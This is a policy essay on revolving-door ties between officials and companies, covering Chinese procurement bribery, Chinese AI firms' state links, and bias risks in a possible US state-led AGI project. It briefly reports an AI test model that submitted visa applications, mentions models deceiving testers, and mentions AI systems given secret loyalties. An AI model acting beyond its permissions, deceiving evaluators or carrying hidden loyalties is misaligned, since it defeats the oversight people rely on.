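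Technology executives also sit in the national legislature and the advisory body that meets alongside it. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, and Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, are both legislators. Neither body buys weapons, and the full legislature, which meets once a year, has never voted down a government bill. A seat brings status and a yearly chance to propose policies, such as more state support for AI.

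In Chinese military procurement, people move from industry into oversight, as they also do in the United States. The military sends representatives to factories to supervise contracts, production and repairs. It was short of officers with the right skills, and by 2022 civilians on contract made up about 80 percent of these representatives, Liao and Arostegui report. Many came straight from private companies. Chinese state media complained that they needed retraining in military matters. The complaints did not concern favoritism, but former industry employees may well view late deliveries as companies do.

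Military universities have a more direct route into technology companies because their research can be turned into a business. The chip designer Phytium grew out of processor research at the military's National University of Defense Technology. The United States restricted exports to Phytium in 2021. Phytium makes general processors rather than AI models, and there is less public evidence of officers or military researchers moving into the leading AI labs.

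### Rules on later jobs

Article 107 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Civil Servants* (2018; official English text, China Daily) bars civil servants who resign or retire from taking jobs or doing business directly related to their former work. The ban lasts three years for leading officials at the county or division level and above, and two years for other civil servants.

A former official who breaks the ban first gets a deadline to comply. If she quit the new job before then, she would apparently keep her pay. Otherwise, the market regulator confiscates what she earned, orders the company to dismiss her and fines the company between one and five times her illegal earnings. The article does not provide for prison.

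The ban applies to people who leave public office. It probably does not cover an official whom the Party transfers to a state company, since he has neither resigned nor retired. It also does not cover moves into public office, such as Ma's.

Chinese law restricts officials' resignations more than American law does. Officials need approval to resign, and those in posts involving state secrets may not resign until a set declassification period has passed. An American official with similar knowledge can generally quit at any time and take a job at an AI lab.

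Rules issued in 2017 set the same time limits, according to China Daily's *New limits on Chinese officials seeking new jobs*. Zhuang Deshui, a corruption researcher at Peking University, said the rules should prevent "option corruption", in which an official does favors in office and collects the reward after leaving, Sixth Tone reported. Departing officials had to report their career plans, and their former work unit decided whether a new job broke the rules, according to CCAS, an Indian think tank that studies China. The British defense ministry has the same weakness, since officials there also judge their own colleagues.

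Military officers come under separate rules. The Ministry of Veterans Affairs' *退役军人安置条例* (Regulations on the Resettlement of Veterans, 2024) makes the state responsible for finding work for many people who leave the armed forces. Government agencies, public institutions and state-owned companies must take officers who transfer to civilian work. Officials match people to posts by examination, mutual choice or assignment, and managers who refuse to take their share face discipline.

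The regulations do not exempt state defense companies from this duty and set no cooling-off period for officers who join a supplier. An American colonel joining a supplier might need an ethics opinion letter, whereas a Chinese colonel could in principle be officially placed in the job. Officers who retire as major generals or above follow other rules. No published rule appears to limit their later work for contractors, though the military keeps many of its rules secret.

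Published rules on officers' conduct mostly cover their time in service. In 2020 the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, banned 13 kinds of dealings with outside organizations, including taking money or securities from those visiting military units, according to China Daily. In May 2026 it issued 26 articles on supervising senior officers. SpaceWar reported that the text was not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restricts officers' jobs after they leave the military.

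### Bribery in military procurement since 2023

In July 2023 the military's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons development and procurement, asked the public for tips about corrupt bidding going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period. He was defense minister by then but lost that post in October 2023. In December the national advisory body expelled three of its members, all executives at the state companies that make rockets, missiles and army weapons.

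The purge later reached much higher ranks. The Party expelled nine senior officers in October 2025, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 it removed Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, who had once run the Equipment Development Department. *China gives suspended death sentences to two former defense ministers* (Jiang, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 officers missing or possibly purged.

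On May 7, 2026, a military court gave suspended death sentences to Li and to Wei Fenghe, his predecessor as defense minister. The sentences will become life imprisonment after two years. The court convicted both men of accepting bribes and Li of offering them as well, according to Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026).

The published verdicts did not identify which contracts, if any, the bribes had influenced. *Corruption and PLA Generals* (Gunnell, 2026) suggests that bribery in the Chinese military falls into two main kinds. Officers pay superiors for promotion, and suppliers pay officers for contracts or approval of late equipment. The posts Li held make the second kind plausible in his case, and his conviction for *offering* bribes fits the first. Gunnell presents the link to procurement as an inference. He found that about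 85 percent of officers who faced an official corruption inquiry never received a public verdict.

The case of Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of SASTIND, is much better documented. A civilian court in Sichuan sentenced him to ten years in prison in August 2026. Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) notes that he had also directed the agency's center for reviewing military projects. According to China Daily's *Ex-defense official sentenced to 10 years in jail for bribery* (2026), the court found two kinds of bribes:

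- more than 43.38 million yuan (about $6.4 million) between 2008 and 2025, for using his official positions to help people with matters such as administrative approvals and equity investments;
- more than 11.7 million yuan (about $1.7 million) between 2021 and 2025, for using the influence he still had after retirement to help people with business and project contracts.

Zhang had retired by 2021, but the court dated the first kind of bribe, for official favors, up to 2025. Some of that money may therefore have arrived after he left, which would be option corruption. The second kind involved selling access to former colleagues, which Chinese law treats as a separate crime, "using influence to accept bribes". That offense requires a bribe and an improper benefit, whereas American contact bans apply to a retired official who lobbies on a banned matter even if the request is proper. A salaried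 adviser at an arms company who contacted former colleagues in the same way might be harder to convict in China.

The convictions are weaker evidence than Admiral Burke's. Chinese courts answer to the Party and convict almost everyone prosecutors charge, and the military court did not publish its evidence. Political motives are also likely. The military's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia of undermining Xi Jinping's authority, and Liao and Arostegui doubt that corruption alone explains the timing of the October 2025 purge. Gunnell thinks the explicit bribery verdicts weaken the theory that Xi is merely removing rivals. Both views could be partly right, because if bribery is widespread, Xi can choose disloyal officers to investigate and still find real bribes.

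### iFlytek, Zhipu and DeepSeek

American officials have accused all three companies of helping the Chinese state, but some of their ties are better documented publicly than others. The table separates publicly established facts from the American government's allegations.

| Company | Publicly established | Alleged |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Its chairman is a national legislator; the state-owned carrier China Mobile is a major shareholder | It helped with surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang (Commerce Department, 2019) |
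| Zhipu | It grew out of a Tsinghua University lab; investment funds owned by several cities bought stakes | Its research helps modernize the military (Commerce Department, January 2025) |
| DeepSeek | Its founder met the premier in January 2025 and attended Xi's meeting with business leaders that February | It willingly supported military and intelligence operations (a senior American official, June 2025) |

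None of the established ties involves a general joining a company or an executive taking over a procurement office. iFlytek comes closest to a revolving door because its chairman holds a public office, though not one that awards contracts. Zhipu's ties are mostly financial. City governments that own shares in Zhipu gain if it succeeds, so they have a stake in its deals with their own agencies. Zhipu said the American accusation had no factual basis.

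Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, came from a hedge fund rather than government. Hangzhou began assigning officials to companies in 2019, but there is no public evidence that DeepSeek received one. Liang's meetings with Xi and the premier show that the leadership considers him important, but they don't show that he takes orders from it.

The American official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. That would be good evidence that the military wants to use the models, but weaker evidence that the company cooperated, because DeepSeek releases its model weights for anyone to run. Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool on Meta's Llama, also an open model, without Meta's help. The claim that DeepSeek willingly helped would need evidence of contracts, staff or technical support,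 and the official did not publish any.

### Which way influence runs

For most of the channels above, influence runs mainly from the Party to the company. The Party can appoint a state company's chairman, put an official on a private company's board or summon its founder to a meeting. No company can do the equivalent to the Party. AI companies also need the internet regulator's clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public, a form of control that works without moving anybody. In the United States, the labs' recruits and officials with company stock raise the opposite worry, that companies will shape the state's decisions. (The dispute over Anthropic shows that American officials can also put heavy pressure on a company.)

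The procurement cases do not fit this pattern. In Zhang Jianhua's case, private interests paid a regulator and got what they wanted from the state. If Gunnell is right about Li, suppliers did the same at the top of the weapons-buying system. The Party's power to choose the head of every state supplier did not prevent this, and may have made it easier. Liao and Arostegui argue that the executives' high rank gives them substantial influence over procurement authorities, which often leads to contracts with vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible deadlines. A company can gain from such a contract without paying a bribe or offering anyone a job.

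Suppliers can also take part in military purchasing. In 2024 a procurement agent for a military unit was involved in a major leak of classified information. The agent presented itself as a civilian contractor, but it was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a major weapons supplier and one of the ten state conglomerates.

The claim that influence runs from Party to company holds fairly well for appointments and broad strategy, but poorly for individual purchases. Xi can decide that China will build a new missile and who will run the company that makes it, but he cannot check that every price is fair and every test honest, so he depends on officers and regulators whom suppliers can influence. Tighter control from the top has so far brought more arrests, but not the independent auditors, public contract records or rival bidders that might expose bad purchases earlier.

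## Whether the revolving door would bias a state-led AGI project

An American president who ordered a program to build AGI would depend on other people's judgment, much as Xi does with his missiles. Officials would choose the builders, evaluate the tests and report the results. Many people qualified for that work would have worked for the companies involved, or might want to later.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, was also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive at the time. His Palantir role shows that company ties can matter before a project exists, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

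### Forms the project could take

The government could nationalize the labs, set up its own project or partner with private companies, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Each option would bring in company ties differently.

Nationalization would turn the labs' managers into officials, and those who owned shares would have a financial interest in the price the state paid for their companies. If the government started its own project, it would have to hire from the labs, and some of those hires would hope to go back. In a partnership, the labs would stay private and sign agreements with the government, so people would keep moving between government and industry as they do now, but with much more money at stake.

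*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership more likely than the alternatives, and proposes bringing in American allies to share the costs. It argues that the government would want companies to take part willingly, rather than with "begrudging participation", and that letting them profit is the most likely way to achieve this.

The government could also compel companies without owning anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and make companies accept defense contracts. If the project took most of the computing power, no one else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this without Congress or the courts.

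Whatever the form, officials would have to make at least five decisions that a private stake or a shared outlook could affect.

| Decision | How an official might favor one company | How an official might favor speed |
|---|---|---|
| Which lab leads | Write requirements that fit its systems | Pick whoever promises the earliest date |
| Who owns the models | Leave the model weights with the company | Give up ownership to get a quick signature |
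| Who may use them | Grant it exclusive rights to sell access | Release them to agencies before testing ends |
| Whether to halt for safety | Treat its failed tests as fixable and a rival's as serious | Set a threshold for halting that no result would reach |
| Who inspects | Choose inspectors from its former staff | Appoint few inspectors and give them little time |

Companies do not always get good terms on ownership. DuPont, which built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant, took a fee of one dollar and left the patents to the government. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it wanted to avoid the same accusation.

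An agency that chooses badly in an ordinary purchase can usually choose again a few years later, but a mistake in an AGI project might be permanent. *AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which AI progresses so fast that whoever builds AGI first can shape everything that follows. The builders might hand power back to others, but only they could decide to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on how fast AI progresses.

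### What the United States had set up by December 2026

No public evidence shows that the government had started a project to build AGI by December 2026. President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, but the name is misleading. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general, and in September he ordered agencies to use it in official communications. The group is a task force that coordinates policy, not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

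*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on October 15. The Force then had 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on AI's risks and the government's role. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He was a corporate lawyer for more than two decades, ran the SEC in Trump's first term and later chaired the investment firm Apollo. There are three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer and former Senate aide, heads the Federal Trade Commission. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm he had helped build since 2009, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.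 Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, sold his xAI shares in January 2026 and is to build a system through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems.

The Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which David Sacks co-chairs, to write its report on AI risk. Sacks is also an external participant in the Force, along with the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

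The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 members, and Scientific American reported that all but one were leading technology executives. The exception is the physicist John Martinis. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, so two members have a direct stake in a frontier lab. Seven others lead companies that could supply an AGI project. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su sell AI chips, Michael Dell sells servers, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle rent out computing power, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard are developing reactors that could power data centers.

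Several departments have their own bodies:

- The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had made the July 2025 agreements with the labs, the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services, had earlier led the military's Project Maven and reports to Michael, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.
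- The Justice Department has a task force that coordinates its AI cases and gives advice on legislation.
- The Commerce Department can restrict exports of models, as it did with Anthropic's in June, and has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that held technical meetings during that dispute.

In September, six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On December 3 they met members of the Force and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because each company would hire its own auditor, the auditors would have a reason to please the companies they check.

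### The argument for bias

The case that the revolving door would bias an AGI project has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a few companies employ people who can build frontier models or judge them.
2. The officials who run the project would therefore come from those companies or hope to join them.
3. Such ties shift officials' judgment, even when nobody makes a bargain.
4. Secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing.
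5. So the project would favor certain companies and leave them with unusual power.

Writers on centralized AGI projects usually make only part of this argument. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) comes closest to the fourth premise and the conclusion. It argues that a single project would concentrate power and leave fewer people with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralizing would be "probably net bad". Its argument doesn't depend on officials' careers.

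*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leans the other way, since it treats the companies' interest in profit as a way to make the project work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project would be good, but she wants a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. If the first premise is right, many of those experts would come from the labs the board oversees.

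### Are the people so scarce?

The first premise is mostly right for now. The government created the Tech Force partly because it had pushed out so many of its own technologists. The Manhattan Project could recruit physicists from universities, but most people with experience training the largest models work at companies.

But the scarce resource is people, and they can change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and had a competing lab within a couple of years. A government that paid well could in principle hire a team without favoring any lab. Automation might make this harder. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should plan for AI systems doing more of the research, in which case it would need fewer people but depend more on whoever owned the best systems.

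People who accept that expertise is scarce often argue, against critics of the revolving door, that excluding experts with company ties would do more damage than their bias would. The strength of this objection depends on which ties the government treats as disqualifying.

Suppose 100 people are qualified to judge whether a model is safe, and 90 of them have ties to one of five labs, 18 to each. If officials exclude only those tied to the lab whose model they are testing, 82 remain. If they exclude everyone tied to any lab, 10 remain. The scarcity of experts is therefore a much better reason not to ban people with lab experience than it is to let a lab's former staff judge that lab.

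### Where the decision-makers come from

The second premise fits the Force less well than one might expect. None of its four leaders came from a frontier lab, and Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

The ties are mostly to companies that finance or supply the labs. Kupor spent most of his career at Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the council that will write the risk report for Kupor's task force. Stanley came from a company that rents computing to AI developers. People with such backgrounds may care more about the growth of the whole industry than about which lab wins. R&D World's *How one corner of Silicon Valley captured Trump’s science and tech council* treats the council as captured, though it only gives advice and officials can ignore it.

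There is better evidence that officials leave for the labs. Dan Driscoll went from running the Army to advising OpenAI within about two months, and Thomas Lind went there from the White House cyber office. Anyone now writing AI policy can see that such jobs exist. A real AGI project would also need hundreds of technical managers below the Force's leaders. The premise is more plausible for these managers, because lawyers and venture capitalists could not do those jobs.

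### Political loyalty and Anthropic's failed protection

A president might overrule officials with company ties. Trump left Sam Altman and Elon Musk off his science council (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), although OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the Pentagon. The Force, whose members include the vice president and the defense secretary, delivers its findings to Trump and his chief of staff. On this view, a company's standing with the president matters more than having former employees in government.

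Anthropic best illustrates that ties to former officials do not reliably protect a company. It hired or appointed former officials of both parties, including a former acting defense secretary, and the Pentagon still excluded it as a supply-chain risk.

The example is weaker than it seems. Many of Anthropic's best-known hires had worked for President Biden, which annoyed Trump's officials, and nobody knows how the company would have fared without them. Anthropic also kept some standing with the rest of the government, since it signed the accord and attended the December meeting. The premise can hold even if companies with ties lose some disputes, because it requires only that ties change some decisions.

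Large companies can often reach officials without hiring anyone. Axios reported that in 2026 Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. This kind of access weakens the case that the revolving door gives companies their influence, though it doesn't make that influence any smaller.

Political loyalty would also produce a bias. An official who wants to please the president might choose whichever lab the president likes, and no rule about jobs or shares would cover that. The two biases can also combine. If the president finds several companies acceptable, a loyal official may still choose the one she hopes will hire her.

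### The dollar-a-year men

The United States has put company executives in charge of a huge state program before. In 1940 and 1941 it recruited hundreds of them to organize war production. Many kept their company salaries and took a token dollar a year from the government. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran the Office of Production Management with Sidney Hillman, a union leader.

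The Senate committee that Harry Truman chaired to investigate the defense program attacked this arrangement in its first annual report, in January 1942. It noted that companies with men in the agency had won billions of dollars in contracts. But its main complaint was that men on company salaries would see the government's problems as their industries did, and that their presence worked much like lobbying. It was less concerned with whether they had steered contracts to their employers.

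When the committee examined an aluminum shortage in 1941, it found that officials had accepted assurances of ample supply from Alcoa, long the only American producer. Carmakers went on building civilian cars through most of that year, and the committee blamed the agency for not converting their plants sooner. In both cases the industry's outlook slowed the program. Companies were making money from civilian customers and feared being left with surplus factories after the war.

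Roosevelt replaced the agency with the War Production Board that January and put Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive, in charge. Nelson told Truman's committee that he still needed dollar-a-year men, because many experienced executives had financial commitments they could not meet on a government salary. He kept them but barred them from decisions that directly affected their own companies. Truman disliked the practice but did not stop him.

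American production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to more than 95,000 in 1944. The Smaller War Plants Corporation, a wartime federal agency, calculated that the 100 largest corporations received about two-thirds of the value of prime contracts from 1940 to 1944. General Motors alone received about 8 percent.

Critics of the revolving door should concede that, as this episode shows, a program full of conflicts of interest can still achieve its main goal. But the output does not prove that the executives were unbiased or even useful, since the government was paying for most of the new factories and would have bought a great deal from anyone. General Motors' share does not prove favoritism either, because the company was the largest manufacturer in the country before the war.

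Wartime production is a reassuring but imperfect guide to an AGI project. Officials could count aircraft, and pilots soon found out if a plane flew badly, but there is no comparable measure of how safe a model is. There were also enough carmakers and aircraft companies that one company's failure did not stop the program.

### Favoring a company and favoring speed

The labs are rivals, so their former employees might cancel out each other's biases. This could work for decisions between companies if the officials come from a balanced mix of labs.

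Suppose five labs compete to lead the project, and five evaluators score them out of 100. Each evaluator used to work at a different lab and adds 10 points to that lab's score. Each lab's average rises by 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points, and the ranking stays the same. If three evaluators came from lab A and one each from B and C, lab A's average would rise by 6 points, B's and C's by 2, and the other two labs' by nothing, so lab A could beat a slightly better rival.

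Suppose the evaluators must also judge whether the next training run is too dangerous, and the project halts if they put the chance of a serious accident above 3 percent. The evidence supports an estimate of 5 percent, but people at all five labs have grown used to such risks, and each evaluator estimates 2 percent. The average is 2 percent whatever mix of labs the government draws its evaluators from, so the run goes ahead.

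Competition between companies doesn't correct a belief they all share, and a shared belief in speed would also be harder to notice than favoritism toward one lab. Favoritism gives the losing labs a reason to complain, but if all the officials favor building faster, every company may be content.

Some evidence suggests that the current officials lean this way. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", and Khaleej Times reports that Trump had insisted on American primacy. Kupor argued against a broad slowdown, saying that adversaries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Justice Department's task force is instructed to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).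 Seven of the science council's 13 members could supply an AGI project, and they would gain from a larger one whichever lab led it.

However, the revolving door may explain little of this. Clayton does not come from the industry, and he was describing a goal the president had set. Competition with China would also push a career official who owns no shares toward speed. Forethought expects a central project to face the same pressure, because a government that created it to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time. That pressure would remain even if the project employed no former lab staff.

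The same officials have supported some checks. Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work. The Force's leaders warned the labs that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to press reports, the charter also includes the question of whether the law should require labs to report breaches.

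Lab experience could make an official more cautious. Executives at the labs disagree about safety, and Anthropic has acknowledged that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. An engineer who has watched a model deceive its testers may be quicker to call a halt than a general who has only seen it work. In 1941 the executives' outlook delayed expansion, so industry experience does not always favor haste. What their industry expects to gain matters more. Most of the companies around an AGI project expect to gain from building more, sooner, although a lab already ahead might welcome a pause that also bound its rivals.

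### Whether secrecy weakens the checks

Truman's committee also provides the best evidence on secrecy. It was the most effective critic of wartime contracting, but it did not examine the war's most secret large program after Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, intervened. In June 1943 Stimson asked Truman to call off an inquiry into DuPont's plutonium plant at Hanford, and Truman agreed. Stimson did not fully brief him on the bomb until April 1945, after Truman had become president.

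An AGI project would probably be highly secret, given how much a stolen model would be worth. Most of the known revolving-door scandals came to light because a rival, a reporter, a colleague or a former lover complained, and secrecy would leave fewer people able to do that. Oracle sued over the JEDI contract, but a losing lab could not sue over a decision it never heard about. Forethought adds that a single project could more easily give its AI systems secret loyalties to a person or group, because there would be fewer independent experts to discover them.

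The strongest objection is that congressional committees, inspectors general and auditors with clearances can examine secret programs. Information can also move quickly inside a closed system. In 1959 the government set up a special channel for urgent intelligence, and Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the time such messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one within a year. She proposes adapting it for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities. Such a channel helps if leaders want to hear the warning, but leaders who share the builders' confidence may still dismiss it.

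Secrecy could also reduce some biases, because companies outside the project would find it harder to lobby for a requirement they did not know officials were writing. Companies inside the project would be the only ones with access to those officials, so secrecy would reduce bias less in a partnership with one or two labs than in a project the government staffs itself.

### Whether power would concentrate anyway

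The argument's conclusion is that the project would both favor certain companies and concentrate power. It would probably concentrate power even if every official were impartial. Forethought attributes the concentration to the removal of competing projects, everyone else's reduced access to advanced AI, and the project's closeness to the government. Those effects would remain even if one lab won the lead in an honest competition.

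Company ties would matter more for who gets the power and on what terms. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. It also warns that such arrangements would be easier to reverse than real competition between projects, because they would depend on policy. Some of the officials deciding whether to keep these arrangements might hope to work for the company that would gain most from ending them.

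## Which restraints would address which bias

Most proposals for slowing the revolving door target generals who join defense contractors, and several would not cover the frontier AI labs. The table matches each restraint to the bias it would mainly reduce. Its estimates of how much each restraint would hurt recruitment are rough judgments, because hardly anyone has measured this.

| Restraint | Bias it mainly addresses | Recruitment cost | Easiest way round it |
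|---|---|---|---|
| Longer ban on pay | Hope of a future job | High for appointees and specialists | Join a company the ban does not cover |
| Ban on behind-the-scenes advice | Inside knowledge | High | Advise in private |
| Public register of ethics opinion letters | Access and hope of a job | Low | Describe the job vaguely |
| Compulsory sale of shares | Stake kept in a company | Moderate | Hold shares the rule leaves out |
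| Published waivers | Stake kept in a company | Low | Give percentages, not amounts |
| Recusal | Stake, and job talks already under way | Low, but experts can do less | Start job talks after the decision |
| Decisions by panels | One member's bias | Low, but needs more staff | Set the criteria first |
| Higher pay or permanent staff | Hope of a future job | None; costs money | Absorb the industry's outlook anyway |

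### Bans on jobs

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed one of the strictest bans. Under her *Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-corruption Act of 2019*, as summarized by LegiScan, contractors averaging more than $1 billion in revenue from the Pentagon or the government's nuclear program could not employ or pay certain former defense officials for four years. She reintroduced a four-year ban in 2023. Hartung and Fisher would bar four-star officers from working for companies with at least $1 billion a year in Pentagon contracts.

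Both thresholds would probably leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose known Pentagon business is far smaller, so Dan Driscoll could still have gone from the Army to OpenAI. The thresholds would also miss many moves into the arms industry. *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that about 2 percent of former senior defense officials worked for the ten largest contractors and a quarter for the largest 100. A lower threshold would cover the labs, but also small companies that officials interviewed for the study said might never enter the defense market without a former official's help.

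Warren has also won commitments from individual nominees. In 2021 she put holds on the nominations of Frank Kendall for Air Force secretary and Heidi Shyu for the technology post Emil Michael now has. Both agreed not to work for defense firms for four years after leaving office, according to *Warren Extracts Agreement for Nominees to Refuse Defense Industry Work for 4 Years* (2021). This method works only for posts that need Senate confirmation, and only if a senator is willing to cause a delay.

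POGO considers a two-year ban long enough. It cites the study of lobbyists who had worked for senators, which found that their revenue fell by 24 percent when their senator left office. But that finding supports a ban that lasts until an official's colleagues have left, and critics quoted by Government Executive in 2018 pointed out that many of those colleagues are still there after two years.

### Advice and disclosure

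In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to remove the ban on behind-the-scenes work from section 1045, the lobbying law for retired generals. It also wanted to drop the law's one-year limits on one- and two-star officers but keep the two-year limits on higher ranks, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*. In 2020 both armed services committees had rejected an attempt to weaken the law. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the final defense bill.

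Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Responsible Statecraft that the change would help companies win contracts through connections instead of quality. Public Citizen suggested that Pentagon leaders from industry were looking after their own job prospects.

Levine and colleagues argue that a ban on background work has little to do with improper influence. That is persuasive about access, since a colonel cannot defer to a retired general if he doesn't know she helped write the pitch, but less so about inside knowledge. Her knowledge of which argument will persuade the colonel may not be confidential, but it is still an advantage her employer has paid for. A ban limited to programs she oversaw would cover her most valuable advice and leave her free to do other work.

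POGO built its own database of job moves to show what the Pentagon's unpublished database of ethics opinion letters might look like if it were public. Britain already publishes much of its advice to former ministers. A public register would do little harm to recruitment, and it could raise the chance of catching favors. In the model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, raising that chance reduced leniency far more than extending the contact ban did.

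A register would have a gap for the labs. According to Levine and colleagues, the Pentagon's ethics office does not count other transaction agreements as acquisitions under the rule that requires the letters. An official whose only large purchase was a prototype agreement with a lab would therefore not need a letter. Congress could fix this by changing the definition of an acquisition to include these agreements.

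POGO backs three bills on special government employees. One would limit how long they serve and list them in a public database. The second is the Warren and Stansbury bill. The third would stop the government from awarding contracts to these employees, their close relatives or companies they control. Elon Musk had left government by the time xAI got its Pentagon agreement, so the third bill would not have blocked the agreement unless the bill also covered former employees.

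### Shares and recusal

A law known as section 988 already forbids certain senior defense officials to own more than $15,000 of stock in any of the ten largest contractors, and it allows no waivers. Levine and colleagues explain that Congress might prefer a forced sale to recusal because senior officials discuss everything with one another, often before there is a decision to withdraw from, and cannot check their portfolios before every conversation.

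The same reasoning applies to AI policy, but the law covers only publicly traded stock. Michael's xAI shares were private, and xAI was not a top-ten contractor. An early Senate version would have covered stock in any defense contractor whose value an official's acts could influence. Reviving that version and adding private shares would address the stake bias most directly. Some candidates might refuse to sell at a bad time, though certificates of divestiture ease the tax burden. A forced sale would not address the bias of a Tech Force manager who is on leave and has a job to return to.

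Warren has also tried to extend recusals from two years to four. In 2021 a Senate committee approved her plan, which would keep defense officials off matters involving former employers, clients or competitors, according to Inside Defense's *Warren gets recusal provision into defense bill*. Including competitors makes sense, since a former OpenAI manager can help OpenAI by rating Google poorly. But there are so few frontier labs that the rule could exclude that manager from nearly every decision she was hired to advise on.

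Publishing waivers would let outsiders judge whether an official's stake is really small. Critics could challenge David Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver because it was public, but it gave only a percentage. A useful rule would require dollar ranges.

Most of these restraints apply once a company is involved. In June 2026 Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, filed an amendment that would apply earlier. The text, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would forbid manipulating requirements, evaluation criteria or technical standards to favor anyone. Manipulation would be hard to prove, because an official can usually offer a technical reason for a requirement.

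### Permanent staff and pay

The Pentagon lost nearly 93,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026). The House defense bill would create a chief acquisition talent officer to find and fix gaps in the purchasing staff. Rebuilding that staff would reduce the need to borrow people from companies.

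Higher government pay would make a contractor's offer less tempting. In the earlier example of bids A and B, the job at A was worth $600,000 more to the official than her alternative. If better public pay cut that difference to $400,000, favoring A would be worth 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000 to her, less than the $10,000 value she places on choosing B. The government could not match the labs' pay for top researchers, but narrowing the gap might be enough for people who already want to stay.

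### What cooling-off laws have achieved

State laws offer the best evidence, because states adopted them at different times. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compares legislators in states with and without such laws from 1968 to 2022. The share who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office fell 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 percent. Within two years it fell 5.4 points, from 9.4 percent, though some of these legislators may only have delayed registering.

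The laws also discouraged people from running. About 15 percent fewer new candidates entered, and the share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 points, from 31 percent. The decline in entry was largest among moderates and independents. Fisman and colleagues suggest that committed partisans care less about a later lobbying job. If the same holds for appointees, stricter rules could leave an AGI project with more people who joined for ideological reasons. However, procurement officers differ greatly from elected legislators, and the evidence on candidates' ability was mixed.

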